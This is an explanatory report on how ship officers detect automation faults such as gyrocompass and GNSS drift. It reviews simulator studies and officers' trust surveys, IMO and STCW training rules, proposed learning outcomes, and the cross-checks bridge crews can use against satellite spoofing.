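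### Two faults on a simulated bridge

The closest maritime equivalent to the laboratory experiments is a Newcastle University study, *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman, 2020). The researchers tested 14 qualified officers and 36 cadets in bridge simulators at a British marine college. In three 20-minute exercises, each person kept watch on a bulk carrier heading due north at 14 knots on autopilot. They also received quizzes, a worksheet and a logbook to imitate the paperwork officers do on watch. The researchers monitored them by camera and microphone and timed how long each person took to react.

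In one exercise, set at midnight, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard after 11 minutes and the ship began to turn. The rate-of-turn indicator froze, but the radar showed the turn, the stars moved across the windows and the magnetic compass clicked. An off-course alarm sounded just under four minutes after the fault began.

In another exercise, set at 08:00, the gyrocompass began to drift by 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot followed the false heading and turned the ship at the same rate, while the heading display and the radar kept showing 000°. The magnetic compass clicked here too. The bridge had a second gyrocompass, and a careful look at the movement of the three other ships would have given reason to doubt the displayed heading. The off-course alarm sounded almost seven minutes after the drift began, and the exercise ended about four minutes later.

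The third exercise had repeated fire-alarm tests and no fault that affected the ship's course.

For the rudder fault, 52% reacted before the alarm and 90% by the end. For the gyro drift, 16% reacted before the alarm and another 14% after it, so 70% never reacted. These are the numbers who missed each fault, worked out from the percentages that Chan and colleagues give for each rank:

| Group | People | Missed the rudder fault | Missed the gyro drift |
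|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 cadets | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Phase 3 cadets | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Phase 5 cadets | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Academic cadets | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Third officers | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Second officers | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 5 | 35 |

Half of the qualified officers reacted to the gyro drift, compared with 8 of the 36 cadets. In groups this small, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in twelve (by Fisher's exact test), so the officers' advantage is likely but not certain. Second officers did no better than third officers. The reaction rate was higher among people over 21 than among younger people, but rose little after that. One of the 16 people aged 21 or under reacted, compared with 5 of 12 aged 22 to 25, 6 of 14 aged 26 to 29 and 3 of 8 aged 30 or over.

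Reactions differed most by education. Seven of the 11 people with degrees reacted, but only 8 of the other 39 did. Chan and colleagues suggest that better-educated participants had more watchkeeping experience. Rank, age and education probably overlapped, and the study does not separate their effects, so it is not evidence that a degree itself makes an officer more observant.

### What the gyro result can and cannot show

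The difference between 90% and 30% does not necessarily show the effect of trusting a machine, because the two exercises also differed in the time of day, the traffic, the speed of the turn and, most importantly, the evidence available. After the rudder fault, the radar showed that something was wrong. During the gyro drift, the heading display and the radar agreed with each other because both used the faulty gyrocompass, just as the chart marks and radar map had agreed on the *Royal Majesty*. People may have missed the drift because they trusted the autopilot, or because the evidence was harder to find.

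Chan and colleagues say only that complacency or bias possibly explains the result. They did not record where people looked or how often people compared the compasses. They also had no group steering by hand, which would have shown how many people miss a gyro drift without an autopilot.

Moray and Inagaki's point applies here. The drift went on for 6.9 minutes before the alarm. An officer who compared the gyrocompass with the magnetic compass every 10 minutes, and recognised any difference at once, would catch the drift before the alarm about 69% of the time. With a comparison every half hour, the officer would catch it 23% of the time. STCW requires officers to compare the compasses frequently but gives no interval, so it can't be used to decide which of these officers is complacent.

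At 14 knots, a ship turning at 3 degrees a minute is only about 0.3 nautical miles to the side of its intended line when the alarm sounds. That is a nuisance in an empty ocean, but with another ship 3 miles away, as in the exercise, it could make a safe passing distance unsafe. Failing to react after the alarm is the hardest failure to excuse, because the alarm signalled that the ship was off course regardless of how often people checked. Of the 42 people who had not reacted by then, 35 still did nothing in the remaining four minutes.

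### A second report on 28 officers and cadets

Newcastle researchers published a further analysis in 2022, covering 14 officers and 14 final-phase cadets. Twelve of the 28 reacted to the gyro drift, seven of them before the alarm. The analysis probably reuses data from the 2020 experiment rather than replicating it. That experiment also had 14 officers and 14 cadets in the last phase listed, and 12 of those 28 reacted. In both reports, the fastest reaction took 213 seconds and came from someone who had completed the same advanced navigation course. The two reports should count as one body of evidence until someone shows that the participants were different.

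In the later analysis, nine of the 12 people who reacted had done the fire-alarm exercise before the gyro exercise, and three had done the gyro exercise first. The repeated alarms may have made people more alert, or they may have had time to get used to the simulator. If participants chose their own order, as described in the 2020 report, more confident people may also have chosen differently.

Only one of the participants who completed more than half of the paperwork reacted to the drift, and only after the alarm. This fits the laboratory finding on competing tasks, but it could also be that participants who noticed the ship turning put the paperwork down. An experiment could settle this by giving paperwork to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

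Among the 28, five of the 14 who had taken extra training in automated systems reacted to the drift, compared with seven of the 14 who had not. Because the training was not randomly assigned, this comparison is weak evidence of whether it helps or harms. But it gives no reason to generalize from the second officer who had taken a course and reacted fast. Controlled trials of training methods are a separate body of evidence.

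Many of those who reacted switched to manual steering, corrected the course and then switched the autopilot back on. That would be a reasonable response to a passing disturbance, but if the gyrocompass is still drifting, the autopilot will take the ship off course again. The researchers timed the first reaction, so an officer who noticed the symptom but did not find the fault would get full credit.

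### A false position that moves slowly

In *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam (2022) of the University of Plymouth tested a GPS fault on 60 navigation students, more than 60% of whom had some training experience at sea. During a one-day workshop, groups of five or six took a ship through the traffic lanes off Land's End on a full-bridge simulator, while the GPS position moved 300 metres further from the ship's true position every two minutes.

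The students took an average of eight minutes to notice that the displayed position was wrong, by which time it was 1.2 kilometres out. The error was visible on the chart display, where the radar picture laid over the chart no longer matched the coastline. Even groups that noticed within three minutes struggled to work out which direction the position had moved. Several could not think of other sources, such as the radar or gyrocompass, to help find their position.

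In a second exercise, students suddenly lost rudder and engine control on the way into a port, and they noticed quickly. A sudden failure changes what the ship does, unlike a slow drift, which leaves each new position looking much like the last. The researchers had made a collision unavoidable, so the exercise could not show whether noticing sooner helps.

The average of eight minutes comes from only 10 to 12 groups. Each group had several people who might spot the error, while an officer alone on watch has no such help. The students had also answered a questionnaire on cyber security before the workshop, so they may have expected an attack. Both circumstances should have made detection easier than on a real night watch. However, Palbar Misas and colleagues expect experienced mariners to turn to other sources sooner than students, though they did not test any. The Newcastle officers' results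 suggest that experience might help but is far from a guarantee.

### Officers who say they distrust automation

If trust in machines causes these failures, sceptical officers should be safer, and Norwegian officers appear sceptical. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) identified twelve concerns about autonomous ships in written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), published by Norwegian SciTech News, which presents the university's research, lists the concerns.

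Four concern the equipment: whether it is reliable, whether it has backups, whether it can cope with bad weather and traffic, and whether it is easy to use and comes with training. Five concern people: human control in general, the ability to override the system, a continued human presence, enough crew, and the competence and awareness of seafarers. The other three concern how emergencies are handled, what happens to tasks such as maintenance and evacuation, and the need to introduce the technology gradually.

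Aalberg was surprised by how many respondents worried most about their own skills. One officer wrote, "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything." The NTSB found the same problem on the *Royal Majesty*, where officers relied on alarms instead of checking the display.

Officers can say they distrust autonomous ships and still be poor at detecting problems, partly because the distrust they report is about a different machine from the ones they use. In an earlier NTNU study, Aalberg found that bridge officers relied on their advanced autopilots but strongly doubted that more autonomy would improve safety, according to Norwegian SciTech News. An officer could reject a crewless ferry and still never think to question a gyrocompass. Aalberg also cautions in *Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* that few such ships exist and that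 views of them may come from rumour.

Officers who doubt their equipment may still act as if they trust it. In the Plymouth questionnaire, 82.5% of respondents said that they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, and 12.5% trusted them strongly. The percentages suggest that only about 40 of the 60 students responded, and Palbar Misas and colleagues do not match individual answers to performance. But because so few respondents expressed strong trust, most groups must have consisted largely of cautious students, and they still followed a false position for an average of eight minutes.

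The 2022 Newcastle analysis compared participants' answers about trust with their performance. Among those who did the fire-alarm exercise first, people who missed the gyro drift reported a lack of trust in autonomous systems. But they answered in the debriefing, when missing the fault might already have lowered their opinion of automation. A questionnaire before the exercise would have given better evidence.

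Knowing how to respond to a fault also doesn't ensure that seafarers will notice it. In a survey published in 2023, 100 seafarers read descriptions of faults like those in the simulator and ranked four possible responses. For a rudder fault, they favoured calling the captain and taking manual control. But the descriptions told them that something was wrong, and noticing that was the hard part in the simulator.

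Given these results, a general attitude is a poor target for training. A lecture on how automation can fail could strengthen an officer's opinions without changing the habit of looking at the radar, seeing 000° and returning to the paperwork. Training has to change a specific action at a specific time, such as comparing the two compasses before starting on the logbook.

### The cost of ignoring a useful system

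A crew can also do worse by checking a system too much or believing it too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation disuse and say false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm to miss as few dangers as possible without considering how rare the danger is, and operators learn to ignore the alarm. The third officers who told an insurer that crews silenced alarms without investigating were describing disuse as much as carelessness. *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* treats both disuse and over-reliance as failures of appropriate trust, and notes how little researchers know about how seafarers respond to advanced systems.

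The most recent claims that a system is worth heeding concern AI lookout assistants. The Maritime Executive reported in September 2026 that real-world test data suggest these systems reduce the risk of collision in difficult situations. The evidence comes from Orca AI's chief executive and from Torsten Pedersen, the manager behind the Seaspan rollout, who now runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet.

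Pedersen's team at Seaspan used the system's recordings to study how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure. They gave captains feedback, identified the best performers and took the data to local pilots whose decisions had contributed to risky patterns. Pedersen says safety improved immediately. The article doesn't give the number of collisions or near misses, the measurement period or a comparison with ships that lacked the system.

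Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. Captains may have benefited from warnings on the bridge, from feedback ashore or from knowing that managers were watching. Only a benefit from the bridge warnings would show that officers lose something by ignoring the assistant. A useful fleet study would compare outcomes after officers acted on correct warnings with outcomes after they dismissed them, and would also count false warnings. Until an independent group publishes such a study, the idea that officers lose something by ignoring these systems remains a reasonable inference.

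The simulator studies barely examine needless interventions. They count people who failed to react to a fault, so an officer who repeatedly switched to manual steering without need would have scored well. Chan and colleagues could have counted needless interventions in the fire-alarm exercise, where the autopilot worked perfectly throughout, but they analysed reaction times only for the two faults. A test of appropriate reliance needs exercises with and without autopilot faults, and must mark down officers who take over from a working autopilot as well as those who fail to take over from a faulty one.

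## Turning rules into learning outcomes

International rules make crews responsible for questioning automated systems, but leave colleges and shipowners to decide which checks a trainee should make, under what conditions and how well. For example, before a college can mark down an officer for overriding a working autopilot, it must decide what the officer should have done instead.

### What the MASS Code expects of a crew

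The MASS Code covers only ships that a flag state treats as autonomous, but it contains a compact description of the job. IMO expects everyone responsible for managing such a ship's operations, on board or ashore, to be able to:

- understand and interpret the system's outputs
- supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate"
- intervene or override the system if required.

Suppose the container ship is navigating autonomously in open water and the software starts a turn to starboard. The officer interprets the output by identifying which ship the turn is meant to avoid and the predicted passing distance. To verify the decision, the officer might measure the other ship's range and bearing by radar and check the turn against the collision regulations. If the software has missed a fishing boat on the new course, the officer overrides the turn.

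Crew should also always be "able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. Taken seriously, this keeps every automated task on the syllabus as a manual skill. An officer who supervises collision-avoidance software still has to be able to avoid collisions without it, at short notice. (Giving the crew enough time and information to do so is largely the designers' job.)

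IMO takes STCW qualifications as the baseline for crew training. Crew should also have completed further training suited to their role, including "relevant additional training" in the technologies on board, and have evidence that they can operate the ship as their duties require. Where a centre ashore runs some of the ship's functions, the crew and remote operators should practise responding to emergencies and system failures together.

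The Code sets out these duties but doesn't specify training topics, minimum hours or a pass mark. The words "as appropriate" leave open how often an officer should verify a decision, which is much the same question that Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to answer before calling anyone complacent. The Code is also non-mandatory, so the duties are only recommendations unless a flag state makes them binding.

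A course designer can find much of the missing content in the documents that IMO expects for each ship. The safety certificate comes with a record that summarises which tasks people perform and which are left to software. The operational envelope gives the limits that trainees have to recognise. The design documents for each autonomous system should list its reasonably foreseeable malfunctions and the resulting degraded states, and instructors can use this list for fault exercises with little change.

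A list of faults for trainees to practise will be incomplete. The designers of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot would have left out the failure that put the ship aground, because they had not foreseen it. Besides practising the listed faults, trainees therefore need a way to notice that something is wrong when they have never seen the fault before.

Under the Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if, for example, a fault has taken it outside its operational envelope but it has not entered a fallback state. If the software does not detect the problem, it may not raise an alarm. Officers therefore have to learn the envelope well enough to notice when the ship should have slowed down or stopped but has not.

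The most useful provision for engineers is in the maintenance chapter, where IMO expects qualified people to monitor faults and abnormal conditions, verify their cause and correct them. These people may be on board or ashore, so an engineer's training needs depend on how the work on a particular ship is divided between the two.

### The timetable for binding standards

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed on three steps towards training standards for MASS crews, both on board and remote. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets them out:

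1. high-level provisions in the non-mandatory Code, which the Committee adopted at the same session
2. guidance, which IMO will develop during an "experience-building phase" while governments and companies try out the Code
3. mandatory standards, at a later stage, in "an appropriate IMO instrument".

The Committee gave no date for the third step and did not say whether the instrument would be STCW. The year 2032, often mentioned here, is the target for the MASS Code itself to become mandatory. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the expected dates as 1 July 2030 at the latest for adoption and 1 January 2032 for entry into force. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

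The second step has barely begun, because the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase. The group is due to return to it at the Committee's next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so there is no outcome to report as of early December. STCW is not among the instruments listed for amendment at that session, so new certificate requirements are unlikely to result.

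Two items on the group's list matter for training. The first is Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code, which the Committee postponed until the experience-building phase. The second is a template, which the group is due to design, for reporting experience with the Code. If the group uses it to ask crews about the machine errors they caught, as well as those that led to accidents, the responses could begin to document the successes that accident reports leave out.

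A cadet who starts a three-year course in September 2027 would finish in 2030, well before the earliest date for a mandatory Code. Colleges that wait for binding standards will send several years of graduates to sea without training based on them.

### What STCW already requires

Until then, colleges have to build on STCW. Its competence tables have four columns: the task, the knowledge and proficiency it requires, the methods for demonstrating competence, and the criteria for judging it.

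These tables already deal with the limits of equipment. Watch officers on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more must know the dangers of over-reliance on ARPA and ECDIS. They must also be able to confirm an ECDIS position by other means and allow for the limits of the connected sensors when interpreting the display. Officers on small coastal ships must take account of "the limits and accuracy levels of radar" when interpreting it. IMO's *Comprehensive Review of the 1978 STCW Convention and Code* (2025) quotes this criterion because the table has no corresponding knowledge item on radar navigation. The engineers' tables cover detecting malfunctions and locating faults but have no similar warning about over-reliance on monitoring software.

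A college could meet the requirement on over-reliance with a lecture and an exam question. A cadet who correctly answers that ECDIS depends on GNSS may still go to sea and copy positions from the GNSS receiver every hour, as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* did. The table's criteria for judging competence do little to prevent this. An examiner has to decide whether a trainee has correctly interpreted a display, but the table does not specify whether the trainee should have two minutes or twenty, work alone, or know that a fault is coming.

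The methods for demonstrating competence are untidy too. Governments reviewing the tables counted more than 40 methods and found knowledge or marking criteria in the methods column of some tables. One entry in the review is an objection to an engineering item that allows experience on board to be the only proof of competence. The objection is especially strong for automation because, as the NTSB pointed out, an officer who learns a system on routine days sees very few malfunctions.

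Shipowners have to familiarise officers with equipment installed after the officers qualified. Most training on AI lookout assistants probably falls under this duty for now, and enforcement is weak. According to IMO, STCW's rule on port inspections does not count a seafarer's lack of familiarity with the ship's equipment as a deficiency that may endanger people, property or the environment. An inspector can check an officer's certificate, but it may predate the software.

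### What the STCW review might change

IMO's sub-committee on training has agreed on a list of more than 400 numbered gaps in STCW. A gap is a description of something missing, unclear or out of date. It becomes a requirement only if governments agree on new wording and adopt it. These are the entries closest to automation and data:

| Gap | Who it concerns | What a revision might do |
|---|---|---|
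| 11 | Everyone | Use the same set of action verbs in every competence table |
| 123 and 180 | Deck and engine crew | Cover information management, situational awareness and adapting to change |
| 124 and 181 | Deck and engineer officers | Add situation awareness and decision-making as competences |
| 128 | Deck crew | Update competences for integrated systems and other new technology |
| 143 | Masters and chief mates | Add data science, the accuracy of position fixing, and awareness of false (spoofed) and jammed signals |
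| 173 | Engineers in charge of a watch | Add fault finding in modern systems, and data science |
| 200 | Chief and second engineers | Add practical problem-solving techniques |
| 233 | Engineers and electro-technical officers | Add training on AI, 3D printing and internet-connected devices |

IMO invited governments to submit draft wording for the deck and engine chapters by November 2025, for discussion in 2026. By May 2026 the sub-committee had started the revision and updated its work plan. The Maritime Safety Committee noted this progress but adopted no new competence in automation, data or AI, so course providers cannot accurately advertise training as meeting "the new STCW requirements on AI".

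The gaps listed in the existing tables for deck and engineer officers do not include critical thinking by name. The closest items are situation awareness, decision-making and problem-solving, which are as hard to assess as critical thinking unless they are defined further.

The entries also poorly match who does what on a ship. False satellite signals are listed under masters and chief mates, but a third officer may be the one watching the chart display after midnight. AI is listed under engineers and electro-technical officers, although the AI lookout assistant is on the bridge. Drafters could correct both, since other entries call for deck officers' competences to keep up with technology in general.

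The entries conflict more seriously over celestial navigation. Gap 129 proposes deleting it from the deck officers' tables, including the use of celestial bodies to check compass error, while other entries would only adjust the training, with compass errors in mind. Far from land, the bearing of the sun or a star is one of the few ways to check a gyrocompass against something outside the ship. Most people in the Newcastle experiment never reacted to a drifting gyrocompass, which is a reason to keep this check. Courses could reasonably spend less time on fixing positions by sextant, which is slow and needs a clear sky, but comparing a compass with the sun takes a few minutes and doesn't require a sextant.

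The list does not define "data science." For a watchkeeper, a useful part of it would be learning how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a bearing fault occurs on one day in 1,000. The monitoring software catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the days when the bearing is sound. Over 100,000 days, it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so any one alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If a separate gauge of the same accuracy also shows a hot bearing, and its errors are unrelated to the software's, the chance rises to about 91%. If the gauge uses the same sensor as the software, a matching reading adds almost no evidence. An engineer who can work through this example has learned why false alarms are common even with good software, and why it is worth walking to the machinery to check an independent source.

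### Borrowing from remote operators

More work has gone into listing what remote operators, who supervise ships from a centre ashore, should be able to do. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which advises the EU on ship safety, has competence tables for them that include the item "Interpret data from the system". This item applies almost unchanged to a ship's bridge, but it has the same weakness as the STCW tables because it lists an activity without specifying which data, in what circumstances, or what would count as a wrong interpretation.

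The UK industry code, which the trade body Maritime UK publishes and which is voluntary, has a set of control levels that trainers on crewed ships could borrow. At the "directed" level, the vessel suggests an action and waits for permission. At the "delegated" level, it announces a planned action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. An officer who doesn't respond therefore prevents the manoeuvre at the directed level but allows it at the delegated level. Anyone who moves between ships with different software needs to know which level the system uses before the first alert.

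The MASS Code is more detailed about remote operators than about crew. IMO expects remote operators to demonstrate their knowledge, proficiency and experience for evaluation, to understand how the systems and their components work, and to become familiar with each ship they are assigned to. These expectations make sense for crew on board as well. For example, an officer can hardly tell whether two displays are independent without knowing which components feed them.

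Some of a remote operator's training does not transfer to a crew on board. A crew has little use for practice in watching several ships at once, and needs drills for a lost data link only if a centre ashore controls some of the ship's functions. A competence list written for people in an office ashore is also unlikely to include the checks that people on board can make with their own senses, such as looking out of the window, hearing a compass click, feeling a vibration or putting a hand near a bearing housing. These are among the best independent sources of information on a ship.

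### A general skill or part of the subject?

Where a college should put this training in its timetable depends partly on an old dispute over whether critical thinking is a general skill that people can learn once and apply widely, or is inseparable from knowledge of a subject.

Robert Ennis, an American philosopher of education, defended the general view. He defined critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do, and argued that some of its principles hold across many fields. One such principle is that two witnesses who copied from each other count as one, which applies both to historical documents and to two displays that share a GNSS receiver. But Ennis did not think a general course was enough. He distinguished teaching the principles separately, teaching them openly within a subject ("infusion"), and immersing students in a subject without stating them.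 He favoured combining separate teaching with teaching in the subject.

John McPeck, a Canadian philosopher, objected in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always thinking about something. What counts as a good reason differs between fields, so a person can reason well about poetry and badly about engines. On this view, the principle about witnesses is true but has almost no content. The hard part is knowing that the radar's heading comes from the gyrocompass, and someone who knows that hardly needs the principle.

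The psychologist Daniel Willingham is closer to McPeck's view, though for a different reason. He argues that people tend to notice the surface of a problem and miss its structure, so they fail to recognise a familiar problem in a new setting. A cadet may learn that a chart display and an AIS transmitter can give the same false position, and still not suspect a heading display and a radar that agree. In both cases the two devices can share a faulty source, but the first source is a satellite receiver and the second is a compass. Willingham accepts that students can memorise general strategies, such as looking for contrary evidence, but says they need knowledge of the subject to carry them out.

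The three disagree less about a ship's bridge than their general positions suggest. None of them would expect a cadet who knows nothing about radar to notice a radar error. They differ over how much cadets gain from being told the principle, and how well practice on one system prepares them for the next. These questions call for experiments, and the results of trials on teaching critical thinking are separate from the philosophy.

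A separate module has its own hours and teacher, and a college can add it without rewriting the navigation and engineering courses. It can also give deck and engineering cadets a shared vocabulary. But if its examples are newspaper articles and its teacher has never stood a watch, McPeck's objection applies in full, and cadets may learn to criticise newspaper articles without learning to question ship systems.

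Teaching critical thinking within navigation and engineering solves that problem, but when every lecturer is responsible for it, there is a risk that nobody will teach it. A navigation lecturer can demonstrate a GNSS failure every year without mentioning that the lesson also applies to the gyrocompass.

Infusion seems the best choice for most colleges. The lecturer teaches the principle as part of the subject, states it explicitly, and revisits it using at least two different systems. A short introductory session can cover the vocabulary. The college can then test how well cadets apply the principle to a system they have not practised with. If they learned about shared data sources from GNSS and AIS, the test could use the gyrocompass and radar. Cadets who know how the gyrocompass is connected but still miss the problem need more varied practice, while those who do not know how it is connected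 need more engineering teaching.

### Six outcomes for a deck officer and an engineer

An examiner cannot directly observe whether a trainee "thinks critically about automation", so a learning outcome needs to describe an action. A common format for training objectives, associated with the American training specialist Robert Mager, specifies what the trainee does, under what conditions, and to what standard. The conditions and the standard correspond roughly to STCW's columns on methods and criteria, so a college can fit such outcomes into tables it already uses.

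The verbs in a learning outcome matter, as gap 11 implies, because an examiner must be able to observe what they describe. An examiner can hear a trainee name the sensors behind a display and see the trainee take a bearing, but can't watch a trainee "understand" the display or "be aware of" its limits.

| Outcome | Officer | Conditions | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace an output to its sources | Deck | Radar and AIS give different CPAs for the same ship | Names the sensors and data feeds behind each figure, and does not count a shared one as independent |
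| | Engineer | Software diagnoses an overheating bearing | Names the readings behind the diagnosis, and a sensor or wiring fault that could produce the same result |
| 2. Check without a prompt | Deck | Night passage near a coast on autopilot, with paperwork to do | Fixes the position by radar or visual bearings at every interval in the passage plan |
| | Engineer | Routine watch, with a repair under way | Compares remote readings with local gauges at the times in the standing orders |
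| 3. Notice a disagreement | Deck | The GNSS position drifts slowly and no alarm sounds | Reports the difference while there is still time to turn away from danger |
| | Engineer | A temperature sensor reads too low while the machinery heats up | Reports the difference before the true temperature reaches the maker's limit |
| 4. Identify the mode | Deck | The system changes from normal operation to a degraded state, then to a fallback state | Before giving the next order, says who or what is steering and what the ship will do if nobody acts |
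| | Engineer | Engine control moves between the bridge and the control room | Before giving the next order, says which station has control and which automatic protections are active |
| 5. Accept or override | Deck | In separate runs, the software proposes one safe turn and one towards an unlit boat | Allows the safe turn, overrides the other, and keeps the planned passing distance both times |
| | Engineer | Two identical alarms, one from a hot bearing and one from a broken sensor | Asks for less speed the first time, and keeps the engine running the second time after checking |
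| 6. Report what is known | Deck | Calls the master about an unexplained loss of steering | Gives the mode, the observations and the checks made before suggesting a cause |
| | Engineer | Hands over the watch with a suspect sensor | The relieving engineer can say which reading is in doubt and what to use instead |

The first five rows put the MASS Code's three abilities into practice. The sixth comes from the *Manawanui*, where a mistaken report of lost steering may have misled the officers who came to help. If a report begins with the mode and the observations, the next person has a chance to reach a different diagnosis.

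Apart from the duty to check the position, few of these standards come directly from a rule, so a college must be able to justify them. It can base the time limit in the third row on the distance to danger. Suppose a planned route passes half a nautical mile (926 metres) from shallow water, and the GNSS position drifts by 150 metres a minute, as it did in the Plymouth exercise. If the ship follows the false position towards the shallows, it reaches them in about six minutes. If turning away takes two minutes, the officer has about four minutes to notice the drift. The Plymouth groups took eight minutes on average, which would be too slow here but fast enough if the route passed a full nautical mile from the shallows.

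The same calculation shows whether the second row is strict enough. An officer who fixes the position every 15 minutes could follow the passage plan and still miss a four-minute deadline. The plan is then at fault, and the college should either shorten the interval or have the trainee watch something continuously, such as the radar range of a headland.

The fifth row needs more than one pair of runs. A trainee who always overrides gets only half the runs right, but one who guesses has a one in four chance of getting both runs in a pair right. With four runs in an unpredictable order, the chance of guessing them all correctly falls to one in 16.

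## Teaching crews to cross-check data

An officer who knows that two displays can share a fault still has to decide what to compare, how large a difference matters and what to do about it. A short routine makes these decisions easier to teach, and trainees can practise it on one system before trying it on another:

1. State what the output claims, including the time it applies to.
2. Trace the sensors, data feeds and settings behind the claim.
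3. Pick an independent source.
4. Decide how large a disagreement would matter.
5. Compare the two.
6. Continue, fall back on a method that doesn't use the doubtful input, or call the master.

The order is a suggestion for teaching. Most of the navigational checks come from official guidance, mainly *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1* (2024), in which Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) advises watchkeepers on electronic aids. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

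The fourth step comes before the comparison because a difference is easy to explain away once it is on the screen. The Merchant Marine Academy instructor in Maritime Professional has students do something similar when they plan a turn to avoid another ship. They state the new course they expect before working it out on paper or on the radar, so that a calculation mistake stands out.

### A position that drifts at half a knot

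Suppose the container ship is steering north at 15 knots with the coast to the west. The autopilot is in track-control mode, and the GNSS position starts to slide east at 0.5 knots. The autopilot steers a little to the west to keep the displayed position on the planned route. After 30 minutes, the screen shows the ship on its route, but the ship is 0.25 nautical miles closer to the shore than displayed.

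If ECDIS receives a wrong position, it does not sound an alarm, because, as the MCA points out, it cannot monitor the ship's actual position.

A crew might check whether the ship is on its route at 02:30. The GNSS receiver may display the ship's position to a thousandth of a minute of latitude, about 2 metres, but the MCA puts the usual accuracy of GNSS at 5 to 25 metres, 95% of the time. The position also comes from a single receiver and antenna, so the crew can compare it with radar ranges to two charted headlands, which are an independent source.

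The size of difference that should concern an officer depends on the accuracy of the check. If the officer fixes the position by the range and bearing of one landmark 6 miles away, an error of 1 degree in the bearing moves the fix by about 0.1 miles, so a threshold of 0.05 miles would produce frequent false alarms. A threshold of 0.2 miles allows for ordinary errors, and the false drift reaches it after 24 minutes. If the officer takes a fix every 15 minutes and the drift starts just after one of them, the next fix differs by only about 0.12 miles, which is within the threshold. The officer detects the drift at the following fix, when the difference is 0.25 miles.

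In the worst case, the error is just under the threshold at one fix and grows until the next. The largest error is then the threshold plus the drift speed times the interval between fixes. The last column assumes that each fix takes two minutes.

| Interval between fixes | Largest error before a fix reveals it | Time spent on fixes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.25 miles | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0.33 miles | 8 minutes |
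| 30 minutes | 0.45 miles | 4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.70 miles | 2 minutes |

Hourly position checks would be adequate 10 miles from the nearest danger, but on a route that passes half a mile from rocks, the ship could be aground before the second check.

Officers can often improve on the table by recording the direction of each difference as well as its size. Ordinary errors vary in direction, so differences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 miles, all to the west, suggest a drift even though each is below the threshold.

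### Signs of a false satellite position

Deliberate interference has made unreliable satellite positions a routine concern. According to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026), the MCA issued a guidance note on 1 October 2026 that encourages everyone in the maritime sector to review what they would do without satellite positions. It names the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Gulf region and parts of East Asia as places where reports of interference have increased. Learn Marine's *When Navigation Systems Lie* cites a 2026 survey by the Royal Institute of Navigation in which 79% of 271 respondents had experienced interference and 27% were not confident they could detect false signals. People who have experienced interference may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the 79% figure could be too high for seafarers in general.

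Some GPS interference is obvious. On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) reproduce the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. They think a scheduled GPS test was the likely source. Visibility was good, and all the ships reached port safely.

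A slow drift gives no such warning. A false movement of half a knot changes the displayed speed by half a knot at most, as a weak current might. The receiver's quality figures may not help either. One of them, the horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP), describes how well the satellites are spread across the sky, and lower is better. Britannia P&I's *Navigational Risks at Sea Jamming and Spoofing* (2024), a guide from a shipping insurer, warns of sudden jumps in position even when the HDOP is below 2. Many receivers also test whether the signals from different satellites are consistent, but a transmitter that imitates a whole set of satellites can pass this test.

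The officer therefore needs evidence from outside the receiver. The UK Hydrographic Office (2025) recommends four checks: manual fixes, radar overlay, dead reckoning and depth. The MCA adds parallel indexing, and HKSOA's *Navigating in areas of unreliable satellite signals* (2026), a poster for bridge teams, adds a comparison of AIS symbols with radar echoes. Each has a blind spot that trainees should know:

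| Check | What the officer compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fix | Ranges or bearings of charted landmarks with the displayed position | Any error, if the officer mistakes one landmark for another |
| Radar overlay | Echoes from the coast with the charted coastline | Small errors where tide or ice changes the outline of the coast |
| Parallel indexing | The echo of a fixed object with a line drawn parallel to the route | An error forwards or backwards along the route |
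| Dead reckoning | A position worked out from heading and speed through the water with the GNSS position | A slow drift that looks like a current |
| Depth | The echo sounder with the charted depth | An error over a flat seabed |
| AIS and radar | AIS symbols with the echoes of the same ships | An error that shifts every ship's position equally |

Dead reckoning is good at exposing jumps in the GNSS position but poor at exposing drift. If an unknown current of half a knot sets the ship sideways, the dead-reckoning position will differ from a perfectly accurate GNSS position by 0.25 miles after half an hour, the same difference that the false drift produces. Depth is a more useful check where the seabed slopes steeply. If the seabed deepens by 40 metres per mile, a position error of 0.25 miles down the slope changes the expected depth by 10 metres. At 4 metres per mile, the change is 1 metre,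 which an error in the predicted tide could hide.

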